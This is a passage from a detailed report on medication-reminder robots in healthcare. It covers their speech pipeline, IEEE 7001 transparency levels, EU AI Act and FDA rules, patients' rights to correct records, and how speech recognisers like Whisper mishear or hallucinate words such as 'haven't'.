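# Transparency and correctability of socially assistive robots in healthcare

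## What these robots do and how they are built

A socially assistive robot helps people mainly through speech, gesture and display rather than through physical force. In healthcare, it may remind a patient to take a tablet, lead an exercise session, ask about pain or keep someone company. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020) lists the roles that researchers foresee for these robots, including sorting pills, managing medication schedules, conducting medical interviews and recording symptoms. Medication is a demanding task for a robot that works through speech, because a misheard word or a wrongly changed schedule can cause a missed or double dose.

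These robots vary a lot in shape. Pepper, from SoftBank Robotics, is a humanoid about 1.2 metres tall with a tablet on its chest. ElliQ, from Intuition Robotics, sits on a table. Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) likens ElliQ's abstract body and turning, lit head to the Pixar lamp. Stretch, from Hello Robot, moves on wheels and has a telescoping gripper. Older people in focus groups thought it looked like a coat hanger, according to O'Brien's *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (2026).

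Socially assistive robots help patients through social interaction. A surgical robot cuts and stitches under a surgeon's control, and a delivery robot carries supplies; neither has to talk to a patient. An automatic dispenser is more similar to a socially assistive robot. The HiDO device, the subject of a trial listed in UC Davis' *Improve Medication Safety for People Living with Dementia*, releases the tablets, films each dose with two cameras and gives carers the recordings on a web page. A socially assistive robot leaves the patient to handle the tablets and tries to influence what the patient remembers, understands and decides.

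The line between service robots and socially assistive robots is not sharp. Tavares de Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra (2026), in *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults*, classify medication management as a task for service robots, which give functional and physical help, while Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz count it as social assistance. It can be either, since a robot can fetch the bottle or talk the patient through finding it, and Stretch can do both. It therefore makes more sense to treat "socially assistive" as a way of helping than as a type of machine.

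### Medication tasks and their errors

*A Knowledge Driven Approach to Adaptive Assistance Using Preference Reasoning and Explanation* (2020) describes the robot's medication work as instructing, recording and overseeing. In practice, this work involves five tasks, each of which can harm someone in a different way.

| Task | What the robot does | Example of an error | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
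| Reminding | Speaks or shows a prompt at a set time or after an event | Prompts again after the patient has taken the tablet | Double dose |
| Sorting | Comments while the patient fills a weekly pill box | Overlooks a tablet in the wrong compartment | Wrong dose days later, with nobody watching |
| Guiding a dose | Leads the patient through finding, checking and swallowing | Names the wrong bottle | Wrong medicine |
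| Recording intake | Notes which dose the patient took, when, and on what evidence | Enters a dose that the patient only meant to take | Missed dose, and a doctor who strengthens a treatment that the patient is not taking |
| Answering questions | Replies to questions about a medicine | Gives advice with no basis in the prescription | Patient stops a medicine or combines two that do not go together |

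Reminding is the most common of the five and looks the easiest. A clock or the patient's own movements can trigger a reminder. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire (UNH) put robots into the homes of people with dementia, where sensors start some prompts when the person does a certain thing or enters a certain room (Sanborn, 2025, *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*).

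A reminder can fail even when it comes at the right time. *When a notification at the right time is not enough* (Rehm and Krummheuer, 2024) describes a robot built over 17 workshops with Ida, a resident of a Danish home for people with brain injury, and her carers. The robot played music, which Ida loves, to remind her of upcoming appointments. Once it was in her flat, it started the music on time before physiotherapy, but Ida could not tell why music was playing and grew so agitated that she could not go. By the next day the staff had unplugged it. The same reminder had pleased her in the workshops, because the people around her kept announcing what was about to happen. In her flat the robot played the music without that explanation, and a chime reminding someone to take a tablet could fail for the same reason.

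*Developing Computational Models of Social Assistance to Guide Socially Assistive Robots* (2019) describes a robot that helps a person sort medication. The person places pills on a grid according to the rules of each prescription, then adjusts for events such as a doctor's appointment that moves a dose forward. The robot may offer encouragement or point out that Tuesday morning has too many blue pills, but it does not move the pills. The design uses models of the task, the kinds of help available, and how much help the person needs at that moment to choose the robot's next remark, with the aim of leaving the person in charge.

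Plain software can also keep records and answer questions, as these robots do. *Medication adherence in older adults with chronic diseases*, a 2026 review, describes a Spanish voice assistant for rural areas that works without an internet connection, keeps a daily record of doses and telephones relatives when the user forgets one. It also describes chatbots that talk with older adults about their medicines. A record based on a patient's spoken "yes" rests on much weaker evidence than one based on a film of the patient swallowing.

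### One spoken exchange, part by part

Suppose a patient is prescribed one blood-pressure tablet each morning, to be taken before ten. At eight the robot reminds her to take it. She answers, "I haven't taken it yet, I'll have it after breakfast."

The microphone picks up her voice together with the television and the kettle. A speech recogniser turns the recording into text. An interpretation step then extracts, in a form a program can use, which medicine she means, that she has not taken it, and that she wants to wait. This goes to the decision core, which holds the medication schedule and chooses the robot's next action. It checks that "after breakfast" still falls before ten, sets a new reminder for nine and leaves the intake record empty. A wording component composes a reply ("All right, I'll remind you again at nine"), and a synthetic voice speaks it while the screen shows the same words.

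If the recogniser misses one syllable, "haven't" becomes "have". The interpretation component then correctly reads the sentence as a report that the patient has taken her dose, the decision core correctly records the dose and cancels the reminder, and the voice thanks her. Every component after the recogniser has worked as intended, but the record shows a dose she hasn't taken. This example doesn't establish how often recognisers make such mistakes with patients, but it shows how an error can appear far from the component that caused it.

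Real robots follow this chain with variations. *Does ChatGPT and Whisper Make Humanoid Robots More Relatable?* (2024) describes a Pepper robot that used Whisper to recognise speech and GPT-3.5 to interpret it and reply. GPT-3.5 is a language model, a neural network that interprets or produces text, and its output could also trigger physical actions from a fixed list. *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns* (2024) examines a commercial product for care homes that similarly connects Pepper to OpenAI's ChatGPT, with the reply both shown on the screen and spoken aloud.

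A robot's processing may also run across several computers. Pepper's own processor was too weak to help people with dementia promptly, so the medication system in *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) adds a depth camera on the robot's head and a second computer on its back, connected to Pepper's own computer by Wi-Fi. Each such link adds a point where messages can be delayed or lost.

Designers can make answers easier to process by having the robot ask narrower questions. A Stretch robot in a New Hampshire home asks its owner whether he wants to exercise and then adds "Please answer yes or no". The interpretation step then only has to distinguish between two answers, but the conversation becomes rather stiff.

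A person can inspect only some of these parts. Anyone with permission can play back the recording, read the transcript and compare the robot's reply with both. If the decision core is made of written rules, a pharmacist with a little help could find the line containing "before ten". The behaviour of the speech recogniser and the language model comes from very large numbers of learned numerical values, and no one can look through those values and find why "haven't" lost its ending. *A Knowledge Driven Approach* describes the language tools in socially assistive robots generally as "not inherently interpretable". Most modern synthetic voices are also neural networks, but a listener can check their output by comparing the sound with the text.

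Whether readable rules decide what the robot does therefore depends on how much of the chain a language model takes over. According to Tavares de Carvalho and colleagues, early robots of this kind relied on replies that programmers had written in advance. Newer ones increasingly use language models. If the model only interprets the patient's words and drafts the reply, the readable rules still decide about the tablet. But if one model interprets the words, makes the decision and writes the reply in a single pass, there may be no line about "before ten" to find.

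### The people around the robot

The patient takes the medicines and is usually the one who talks to the robot. A carer is a relative or a paid worker who helps with daily life. A clinician (a doctor, nurse or pharmacist) sets or checks the treatment, and therefore the rules the robot must follow. The operator installs the robot, keeps it running and sometimes controls it remotely. The manufacturer builds and updates the robot, and may be the only one who can change its speech and language components.

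One person or group can hold several of these roles. In the Danish project, Ida and a carer set the week's appointments together by feeding the robot picture cards and pressing one of its seven teeth to choose the day. The research group at UNH operates the Stretch robots, which Hello Robot makes, and develops the AI software that runs on them. In the New Hampshire home that O'Brien visited, Brenda Marquis, who has disabilities of her own, looks after her husband Brian, who has dementia. The robot's programmed care protocol for him, which includes medicine reminders, hangs on their wall where either of them can read it.

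Whether the user or the robot makes the final decision depends on the robot's level of autonomy, meaning how much it does without human input. Olatunji, Falcon and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults*, describe two intermediate levels. At the first, the robot needs the user's agreement before it acts. At the second, it announces an action and carries it out unless the user objects. The second requires less effort from the user, which may suit someone who is tired or ill. But it seems a poor choice for changing a medication schedule, since a patient who has dozed off or not heard the announcement would count as having consented.

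### Transparency, explainability, correctability and robustness

*A Knowledge Driven Approach* asks that a robot for medication be robust, transparent and open to correction. These words need fixed meanings.

A transparent robot gives honest, relevant information about why it acted, in a form the recipient can use. For example, a nurse who wonders why the robot gave a second reminder might see on a screen that the intake record showed no morning dose at 8.20. ElliQ has a modest version of this, using head movements and lights to show when it is listening. Ida's robot gave no such information when it mattered, because the music conveyed nothing about physiotherapy.

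Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use. The robot rephrases the line of text that the nurse reads as a sentence it says aloud to the patient, such as "I'm asking again because I have no note of your morning tablet."

Correctability is the degree to which an authorised person can change the robot's information or behaviour, see that the change took effect, and undo it. For example, a patient's daughter can delete a dose that the robot entered by mistake, see on the screen that the slot is empty again, and restore the entry if she was wrong.

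A robot is robust if it behaves safely and usefully when inputs are missing, wrong or unusual. If the television drowns out the patient's answer, for example, a robust robot asks once more and enters nothing in the record until it has an answer.

A robot can be transparent without being correctable, or the reverse. It might, for example, explain a reminder perfectly but offer no way to change it. Basic questions about transparency remain open. After reviewing 42 papers, Olatunji and colleagues concluded that researchers still need to work out what a robot's transparency feedback should contain, in which mode the robot should give it and when.

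### How far clinical use has come in 2026

The best-documented hospital trial of the year is at the Maugeri Hospital in Milan. Since April 2026 it has been testing Alter-Ego, a two-wheeled humanoid about 120 centimetres tall, in a department for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away control of the muscles. The Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) and the University of Pisa developed the robot. It has arms and hands and can pass objects, so it gives some physical help, but much of its work is social. According to IIT, in remote mode a clinician with a visor and a joystick sees through the robot's cameras and speaks through it. In its semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, it can welcome patients, guide them around the hospital and ask them to rate their pain. One patient enters his pain level on the robot's chest screen, and the ward's nurses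 receive it immediately.

It is unclear how much of this the robot does alone. In June an operator was still controlling it remotely, and it was due to work autonomously from July, according to The Straits Times' *‘Alter-Ego’*. The trial was still under way in August, according to Sky TG24's *Health, un robot umanoide per i pazienti con SLA* (2026), which described the first results only as good acceptance by users. By 17 November the pilot also included Maugeri's site at Montescano, according to La Provincia Pavese's *Un robot in ospedale*. Neither Sky TG24 nor La Provincia Pavese reported whether the robot had begun working autonomously.

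Rachele Piras, a neurologist at the hospital, told reporters that "no-one has considered directly delegating the administration of pills" to Alter-Ego. Nurses notice signs of physical or mental trouble while they hand out medicine, and a robot that took over the task would remove that chance to observe patients, even if it always delivered the right tablet. Piras does foresee the robot later working on its own in patients' homes, providing video, monitoring and reminders to take medicine.

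Companies and public agencies already provide robots that give reminders in private homes. New York State's Office for the Aging has given more than 900 older people a free ElliQ, a robot whose functions include medication reminders. In March 2026, Washington State began offering it to eligible people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, according to Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026). The company says ElliQ is in thousands of American homes. It also reports that 95 per cent of participants in a Washington pilot felt less lonely, and that participants said medication reminders improved their health. These findings come from the seller and rest on what users said, and they don't measure whether participants took the right medicine at the right dose.

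Robots that move around the home are much rarer. Stretch 4, the model in the Marquis household, went on sale in May 2026 for nearly $30,000. UNH's pilot covers five families for about six months each, and a larger randomised trial is to follow. Momotaz Begum, who leads the technical work, said in November 2025 that her group's prototype could run by itself in real homes but was "maintained by graduate students, not a consumer-ready product". SoftBank made about 27,000 units of Pepper, the robot used in many of the published experiments, before it paused production in 2021, and *Innovations in geriatric care*, a 2026 review, finds limited pilots rather than wide adoption.

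Research on the people most likely to need reminders is also small in scale. *Socially Assistive Robots for Community-Dwelling Individuals With Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* (Ndurue, Jao and Akudugu, 2025) covers the 15 qualifying studies of people living at home that a search of three databases found, each with 30 to 66 participants. In October 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch was recruiting adults aged 65 and over to live with ElliQ for about eight weeks. The lead researcher, Melissa Morrow, said that if the robot does not fit into someone's life, her team will count that as a finding too (UTMB, 2026).

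## What the robot must show, and to whom

Planners of a reminder robot have to decide what it will explain before they design it, because engineers cannot add some explanations afterwards. For example, a robot that leaves the whole exchange to one language model stores no separate reason that a nurse could look up later. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) likewise treat transparency as something designers have to build in. Their paper, *IEEE P7001*, presents the draft of IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE that sets testable requirements for transparency.

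### The IEEE 7001 standard

Ethical guidelines for AI mention transparency more often than any other principle. Winfield and colleagues cite a survey that found it in 73 of 84 sets of guidelines. But they consider the definitions vague, and it is hard to test a robot against a vague definition.

IEEE 7001 defines transparency as honest information about the causes of an action, in a form the recipient can use. Suppose a patient asks why the robot is prompting her again. The answer "It is time for your tablet" doesn't meet this definition because it gives no cause, and neither does a line of program code, because she can't use the cause in that form. The definition also covers information from designers, so a manual or a design record can count as transparency too.

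The standard lists five groups of stakeholders, which are users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For a medication robot, the users are patients, carers and clinicians. A bystander might be a visiting neighbour, and an investigator might be someone finding out why a patient took two tablets. The grouping is coarse for healthcare because a nurse and a patient with dementia share the same user scale, although the nurse may need the whole week's record and the patient one short sentence.

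Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that is achievable). A tester checks only whether the feature that a level requires is demonstrably there. The drafters set level 1 at what well-designed robots of the time already had or could easily add, and made some of the higher levels depend on research that was still under way. Winfield and colleagues give these abbreviated versions for robots:

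| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that answers by voice or on a screen | The log in an existing open or industry format, with high-level decisions added |
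| 4 | A "what would you do if …?" function | The log with the reasons for those decisions added |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools from the designers that help investigators visualise the log |

A robot at level 4 for investigators must also meet levels 1 to 3. The users' levels are not cumulative, so a designer may offer the interactive guide instead of the manual. The paper's examples of level 4 questions for a care robot include what the robot would do if the user forgot to take her medicine.

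IEEE published the standard in March 2022 as IEEE 7001-2021, which is free to read and names assisted living robots in its scope, according to AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. The shop page of the same title from ANSI, the American standards body, lists that edition as the most recent and shows no amendments or corrections. The levels in the table come from the 2021 draft, so a hospital writing a level into a purchase contract should take the wording from the published edition.

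The draft sets a very low threshold for compliance. A robot complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a reminder robot with a decent manual and no log would qualify. Winfield and colleagues call a bare claim of compliance misleading and want manufacturers to report a level for each group. A level also shows only that a feature exists, so a robot could reach level 3 for users with explanations that no patient understands. Even explanations that patients understand may not help them. The paper cites one study in which explanations made people over-confident in a model.

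### A specification for a medication-reminder robot

A manufacturer can use the standard to assess a finished robot or to specify a new one. Winfield and colleagues give an example specification for an invented company that wants to sell robot vacuum cleaners to hospitals and care homes. They choose a level of transparency for each group and, for users and investigators, explain why they left some levels out. They advise basing the choice on an ethical risk assessment, which means asking who could be harmed if the robot fails. The same method works for a robot that reminds a patient at home to take her tablets.

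In this example, the robot gives spoken and visual reminders, records doses from the patient's answers, and never touches the tablets. A speech recogniser and a language model, both bought from suppliers, interpret what the patient says. A rule-based decision core holds the schedule. The worst plausible harm is a double dose of a strong medicine.

| Group | Level | What the manufacturer provides | Reason |
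|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 3 and 4 | A manual, and answers to "why" and "what if" questions by voice and on screen | A patient who doubts a second reminder needs the reason before she swallows anything |
| Public and bystanders | 2 | A robot that introduces itself as a machine, visible marks at the microphone and camera, and a notice on what it stores | A visitor's voice can end up in the recordings |
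| Safety certifiers | 3 | A description of the system and its tests, and a model of it that an examiner can run | An examiner can try out a late dose or a clock change without a patient |
| Accident investigators | 4 | Recordings, and a standard log with decisions and reasons | Without reasons, an investigator may be unable to tell a misheard word from a missing entry |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Quality certification, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and audit trails for all three | After a double dose, a court will want to know what the manufacturer knew about the fault |

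The fictional vacuum-cleaner company rejects "why" and "what if" functions because lights and sounds are enough for a machine with few behaviours. That argument doesn't apply to a reminder robot, which works through conversation. The robot can do without the interactive guide of level 2, however, because its "what if" answers can draw on the patient's actual schedule, while a simulation shows how it would treat a typical patient. For example, a daughter who asks what happens if her mother sleeps until eleven would hear the rule for her mother's tablet.

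The robot can reliably explain its actions to a patient only if its decision core supplies the content of the explanation. If the language model composes the explanation freely, it may describe a rule that the robot does not follow, which would fail the standard's honesty requirement. The specification should rule this out with a testable requirement, such as "When the patient asks why within a minute of a reminder, the robot names the medicine, the time limit and the state of the intake record, and all three match the event log."

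A record of the robot's actions alone is not enough for investigators. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* makes the same criticism of the simple data recorders in driverless cars, which showed what had gone wrong but not why. The level 2 specification should also name spoken and displayed text, because "actuator outputs" suggests motors, while the dangerous output of a reminder robot is a sentence.

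The investigators' scale has two problems. Level 3 requires a log in an existing open or industry format, but in 2021 no such standard existed for robots in general. Because the levels are cumulative, a manufacturer that logs every reason in its own format would still score only 2. The scale also begins with a recording of the robot's surroundings, which in this case may be a bedroom. A sensible compromise is to keep sound only from the minutes around each medication exchange and to delete it after a fixed period. Level 5 seems unnecessary for one patient at home, since a few dozen entries a day fit into a readable list, but a hospital with forty robots might decide otherwise.

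For certifiers, the levels above 3 may require source code, everything needed to repeat the tests, and details of the training data. This manufacturer could hand over the rules of its decision core, but it probably can't obtain the training data for components it has bought, and it should record that gap. Winfield and colleagues think an assessment is especially valuable when it exposes such gaps in learning systems.

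Privacy limits how much the robot should show bystanders. Visitors have a fair claim to know that a microphone is on, but a fuller public notice could reveal which medicines the patient takes. The transparency level for lawyers is the same one the fictional company chooses for its vacuum cleaner, and it would be odd to require less of a robot that deals with medicines.

### When European law treats the robot as a medical device

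IEEE 7001 is voluntary. The compulsory rules depend largely on what the manufacturer says the robot is for. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as preventing, monitoring or treating disease. Software that supplies information for treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, so an outside testing organisation (a notified body) must assess it before sale.

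A robot that only announces "It's eight o'clock, time for your tablet" may well fall outside the definition, as a kitchen timer does. A robot that works out whether a late dose is still safe, or one that sends a doctor a record of doses taken so the doctor can adjust the treatment, is much harder to exclude. A manufacturer that advertises better control of blood pressure also weakens its case that the robot is only a reminder.

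A robot's medical device status largely determines how the EU's AI Act treats it. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. Most AI-enabled devices need this assessment, but some class I devices, which the manufacturer may certify itself, fall outside the high-risk rules.

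The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The term no longer covers AI that serves solely for user assistance or convenience and has no bearing on safety, but it still covers AI whose failure would endanger health. A language model that only chats about the weather might therefore be exempt, but it is not exempt if it is also used to determine whether the patient said "have" or "haven't".

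Industry associations and the European Parliament had wanted to move medical devices into the part of the AI Act for products governed mainly by sector law. The Omnibus moved machinery but not medical devices, so medical device manufacturers must comply with both the AI Act and medical device law. A robot with motors that is not a medical device may count as machinery. For machinery, the European Commission must add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The French occupational-safety organisation EUROGIP expects that, in principle, this will spare manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act.

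A robot's other functions can also make it high-risk. The AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes emotion recognition, so a companion robot that infers sadness from a patient's face could fall under the high-risk rules even if its reminders alone would not make it high-risk.

### Duties and dates under the AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) distinguishes the provider, which develops the system (or has it developed) and sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. For the reminder robot, the provider would normally be the manufacturer and the deployer a hospital or home-care service.

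The provider of a high-risk system must give the deployer instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits. The system must record events automatically throughout its life, and the provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. This logging requirement is closer to IEEE 7001's level 2 for investigators than to its level 4, because the Act does not expressly require logs to include the reasons for the system's decisions.

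The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, and the design must help them stay alert to over-reliance. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority for it. A daughter who buys a robot for her mother is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes private use. The provider's duties still apply to that robot, but nobody in the household has a legal duty to oversee it or keep its logs.

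Even when a robot is not high-risk, its provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It usually is obvious with a plastic robot on a table, though perhaps not to a patient with dementia who hears its voice from the next room. IEEE 7001 is stricter. Its Level 1 for the public requires a robot to identify itself at the start of every interaction, and the version that Winfield and colleagues quote makes no exception for obvious cases.

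The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, but it left most of the disclosure duties at their original date, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The dates that matter for a medication robot are these:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most disclosure duties begin |
| 2 December 2026 | Generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as artificial |
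| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers can skip the matching AI Act duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses such as emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices; the matching machinery rules must apply by then |
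| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The European Union also grants a grace period that could matter more than the dates. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before the high-risk duties begin, it may keep selling identical units without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. A medical robot that goes on sale in July 2028 could remain exempt for years, although the 2030 deadline may still apply if it is used in a public hospital. Much will depend on whether putting a new language model in an old robot counts as a significant change, since suppliers replace these models often.

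The EU may remove medical devices from the AI Act's full high-risk regime. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise both the device regulations and the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the European Union. A manufacturer planning a robot today does not know whether device law or the AI Act will contain its transparency duties in 2028.

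### The United States

American law also starts from intended use, so a product is a device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software. In the 2022 edition of its policy on device software and mobile medical apps, this software included programs that help patients manage a condition without giving specific treatment suggestions, for instance through simple prompts to keep to a set dosing schedule. A robot that only prompts seems to fit this description, but if it advises the patient to skip a late dose, it is making a treatment suggestion.

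FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) sets out a similarly relaxed policy for low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. The policy easily covers a robot that reminds people to drink water, but it is a poor fit for a medication robot. A reminder such as "Take your blood-pressure tablet before ten" refers to a disease and sets a deadline. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* explains that references to disease, time-critical use and signs of clinical decision-making can all bring a product under FDA oversight.

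On the same day, the FDA published a companion guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. The exemption it interprets covers software for health professionals, so it cannot cover what the robot tells a patient. It could cover a screen on which the robot suggests a new reminder time to a nurse. The law firm Faegre Drinker warns that the more such software is a "black box" to professionals, the more likely the FDA is to consider it a device. Showing the nurse the reasons for a suggestion may therefore spare the manufacturer much regulation, which is a stronger commercial motive than a voluntary standard can offer. Both guidance documents describe the agency's current thinking and are not binding, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*.

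If the robot is a medical device, the FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices is relevant. A draft from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers use the labelling and the interface to explain to users what the AI component does, how well it performs and what its limits are. Under separate guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can have planned changes to an AI component authorised in advance if it describes how it will test them.

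### Robot safety standards

ISO 13482, an international standard from 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. It excludes robots that are medical devices, so a manufacturer may no longer be able to rely on it once a robot takes on more medical work. A later draft revision widens the scope to service robots in general.

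Most of the hazards in the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 are physical, such as collisions, batteries and loss of stability. The standard also includes harm from incorrect autonomous decisions, and a manufacturer could count a wrongly timed reminder as one. But it contains nothing specific to medicines or misheard speech, and a collision test is little use for assessing a stationary tabletop robot. Certification to the standard would therefore be weak evidence that a robot can safely manage a medication schedule.

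### What patients can require about correction

Neither IEEE 7001 nor the AI Act gives patients a right to correct the robot themselves. In the draft of the standard, none of the levels for users or investigators requires the robot to allow such corrections, so a robot at level 4 for users may still give the patient no way to delete the record of a dose she never took.

The AI Act's power to disregard or reverse an output comes closest, but it belongs to the people the deployer assigns to oversight and applies only to high-risk systems. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, though an explanation would not change the record. That right covers only the high-risk uses the Act lists separately, so it does not extend to a system that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

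Under European data protection law, the intake record is personal data, and a patient can require the organisation that controls it to correct an error without undue delay. The patient has to send a request to a company or a hospital, which normally has up to a month to respond. That can be too slow when the robot makes a false entry at eight, because the entry has to be removed before it cancels the nine o'clock reminder.

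For each kind of information, the specification should state who may change it, how quickly the robot must show that the change took effect, and how that person can undo it. Whoever writes the specification has to add this requirement without help from the standard. For example, the patient might be allowed to correct the intake record and her preferred reminder time, while only the clinician may change the prescribed dose.

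## How speech recognition and language models fail with patients

A patient can ask for a correction only if she notices an error. Many false entries start with a word the robot misheard, and she may never see the transcript. Testing is the main way engineers learn how speech recognisers and language models fail.

### From sound to text

Most of the tests below involve Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI published in 2022. One of the Pepper robots described earlier used it. Newer models are more accurate, but Whisper remains the most popular open model. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million downloads a month for its large-v3 version, compared with 568,000 for the next most popular open model.

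Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows and pads shorter recordings with silence. An encoder converts each window into numbers that represent the sound. A decoder then produces the text one piece (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next piece a probability based on the sound and the text so far, and it stops when stopping is the most likely next step.

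The words already transcribed help the decoder predict the next one. If a kettle drowns out the end of "blood-pressure tablet", the first two words make "tablet" far more likely than "table", and the transcript comes out right. But when the sound carries little information, the output depends almost entirely on the language patterns the decoder has learned. Zolkepli describes the decoder as a language model that takes sound as an extra input. It was trained to produce fluent text, and silence is not one of the pieces of text it can output.

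As a safeguard, Whisper's decoder also estimates the probability that a window contains no speech, and the standard software discards the text if this estimate is above 0.6. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) point out a weakness in this safeguard: the same decoder produces both the text and the estimate used to reject it.

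Whisper's internal values seem to be better evidence of whether a sound was speech than its transcript is. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) compared 400 recordings of speech with 400 of other sounds, focusing on sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. A simple test on the decoder's internal values could separate the two groups, although Whisper had produced confident text for both. A medication robot that receives only the transcript cannot use those values to distinguish speech from other sounds.

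*Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025) tests speech recognisers on Dutch speech. It distinguishes mishearing, where the wrong words sound like the right ones ("this guy" for "the sky"), from hallucination, where the text is unrelated to the speaker's words in sound or meaning. Hallucination is the speech recogniser's form of fabrication. Unlike a mishearing, which changes the patient's answer, it can produce an answer when she has not spoken. The paper also describes looping, where the recogniser repeats a phrase over and over.

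### Word error rate and a lost "not"

Engineers usually judge a recogniser by its word error rate (WER). They compare the transcript with what the person really said, count the words that the recogniser replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I), and divide by the number of words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate can exceed 100 per cent because it also counts words the system adds. In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, each of the 50 worst transcripts contained at least twice as many errors as spoken words.

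Take the patient's answer to the eight o'clock reminder, "I haven't taken it yet, I'll have it after breakfast." Testers often write contractions out in full before they count, which makes this a sentence of twelve words. Here are two possible transcripts:

| Transcript | Errors | WER | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have taken it yet I will have it after breakfast | "not" is missing | 1/12 = 8.3% | The robot may record a dose she hasn't taken |
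| I have not taken it I will have after breakfast | "yet" and "it" are missing | 2/12 = 16.7% | None |

A transcript with half the word error rate of another can still be the more dangerous one, because the formula ignores what each word does in the sentence. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) gives the example of a recogniser that receives the same penalty for replacing "medication" with "medicine" as for replacing it with "celebration".

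An average over many sentences hides even more. Suppose 1,000 patients give the twelve-word answer and the recogniser has a WER of 5 per cent, all of it from missing or replaced words. That makes 600 errors in 12,000 words. About 50 answers would lose their "not" if the errors were spread evenly, but they aren't. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) reports that in older people's spontaneous speech Whisper tends to drop hesitations such as "um", which don't matter to a medication schedule. With a patient who swallows the ends of words, a recogniser with the same WER could get "haven't" wrong much more often.

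Some testers therefore add a score for meaning. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used one. The score combines how well the transcript agrees logically with the original, how similar the two are in meaning and how similar they sound. The organisers derived the weights from the ratings of six human readers. For the question "how do you spell exercise", the transcript "how do you feel exercise" had a WER of 20 per cent but a meaning score of only 42 per cent. The transcript "how to spell exercise" had a WER of 40 per cent but a meaning score of 90 per cent.

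Across the competition's 29 best systems, the two measures gave almost identical rankings (a correlation of −0.96), so the meaning score adds little for a buyer who wants to know which recogniser is better overall. But neither average shows how often a recogniser reverses or invents a statement about a dose, which is what matters for a medication robot. A manufacturer can count these errors directly by testing the recogniser on sentences whose meaning depends on a single word.

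### Error rates by patient group

Recent tests cover many of the kinds of patients a medication robot would meet, but they seldom use sentences about medicines. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, used two smaller versions of Whisper that fit on a laptop to transcribe recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. Alsayegh and Masood studied dysarthria, in which a neurological condition impairs control of the speech muscles. On 17 and 18 September 2025, they sent 732 utterances from eight people to eight commercial services. Zheng and colleagues' competition used recordings mostly from people with Parkinson's disease, and *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025) studied people naming things in single words after a stroke.

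| Speakers | What they said | System | WER | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | Spontaneous speech | Whisper large-v3 | 8.6% | *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* |
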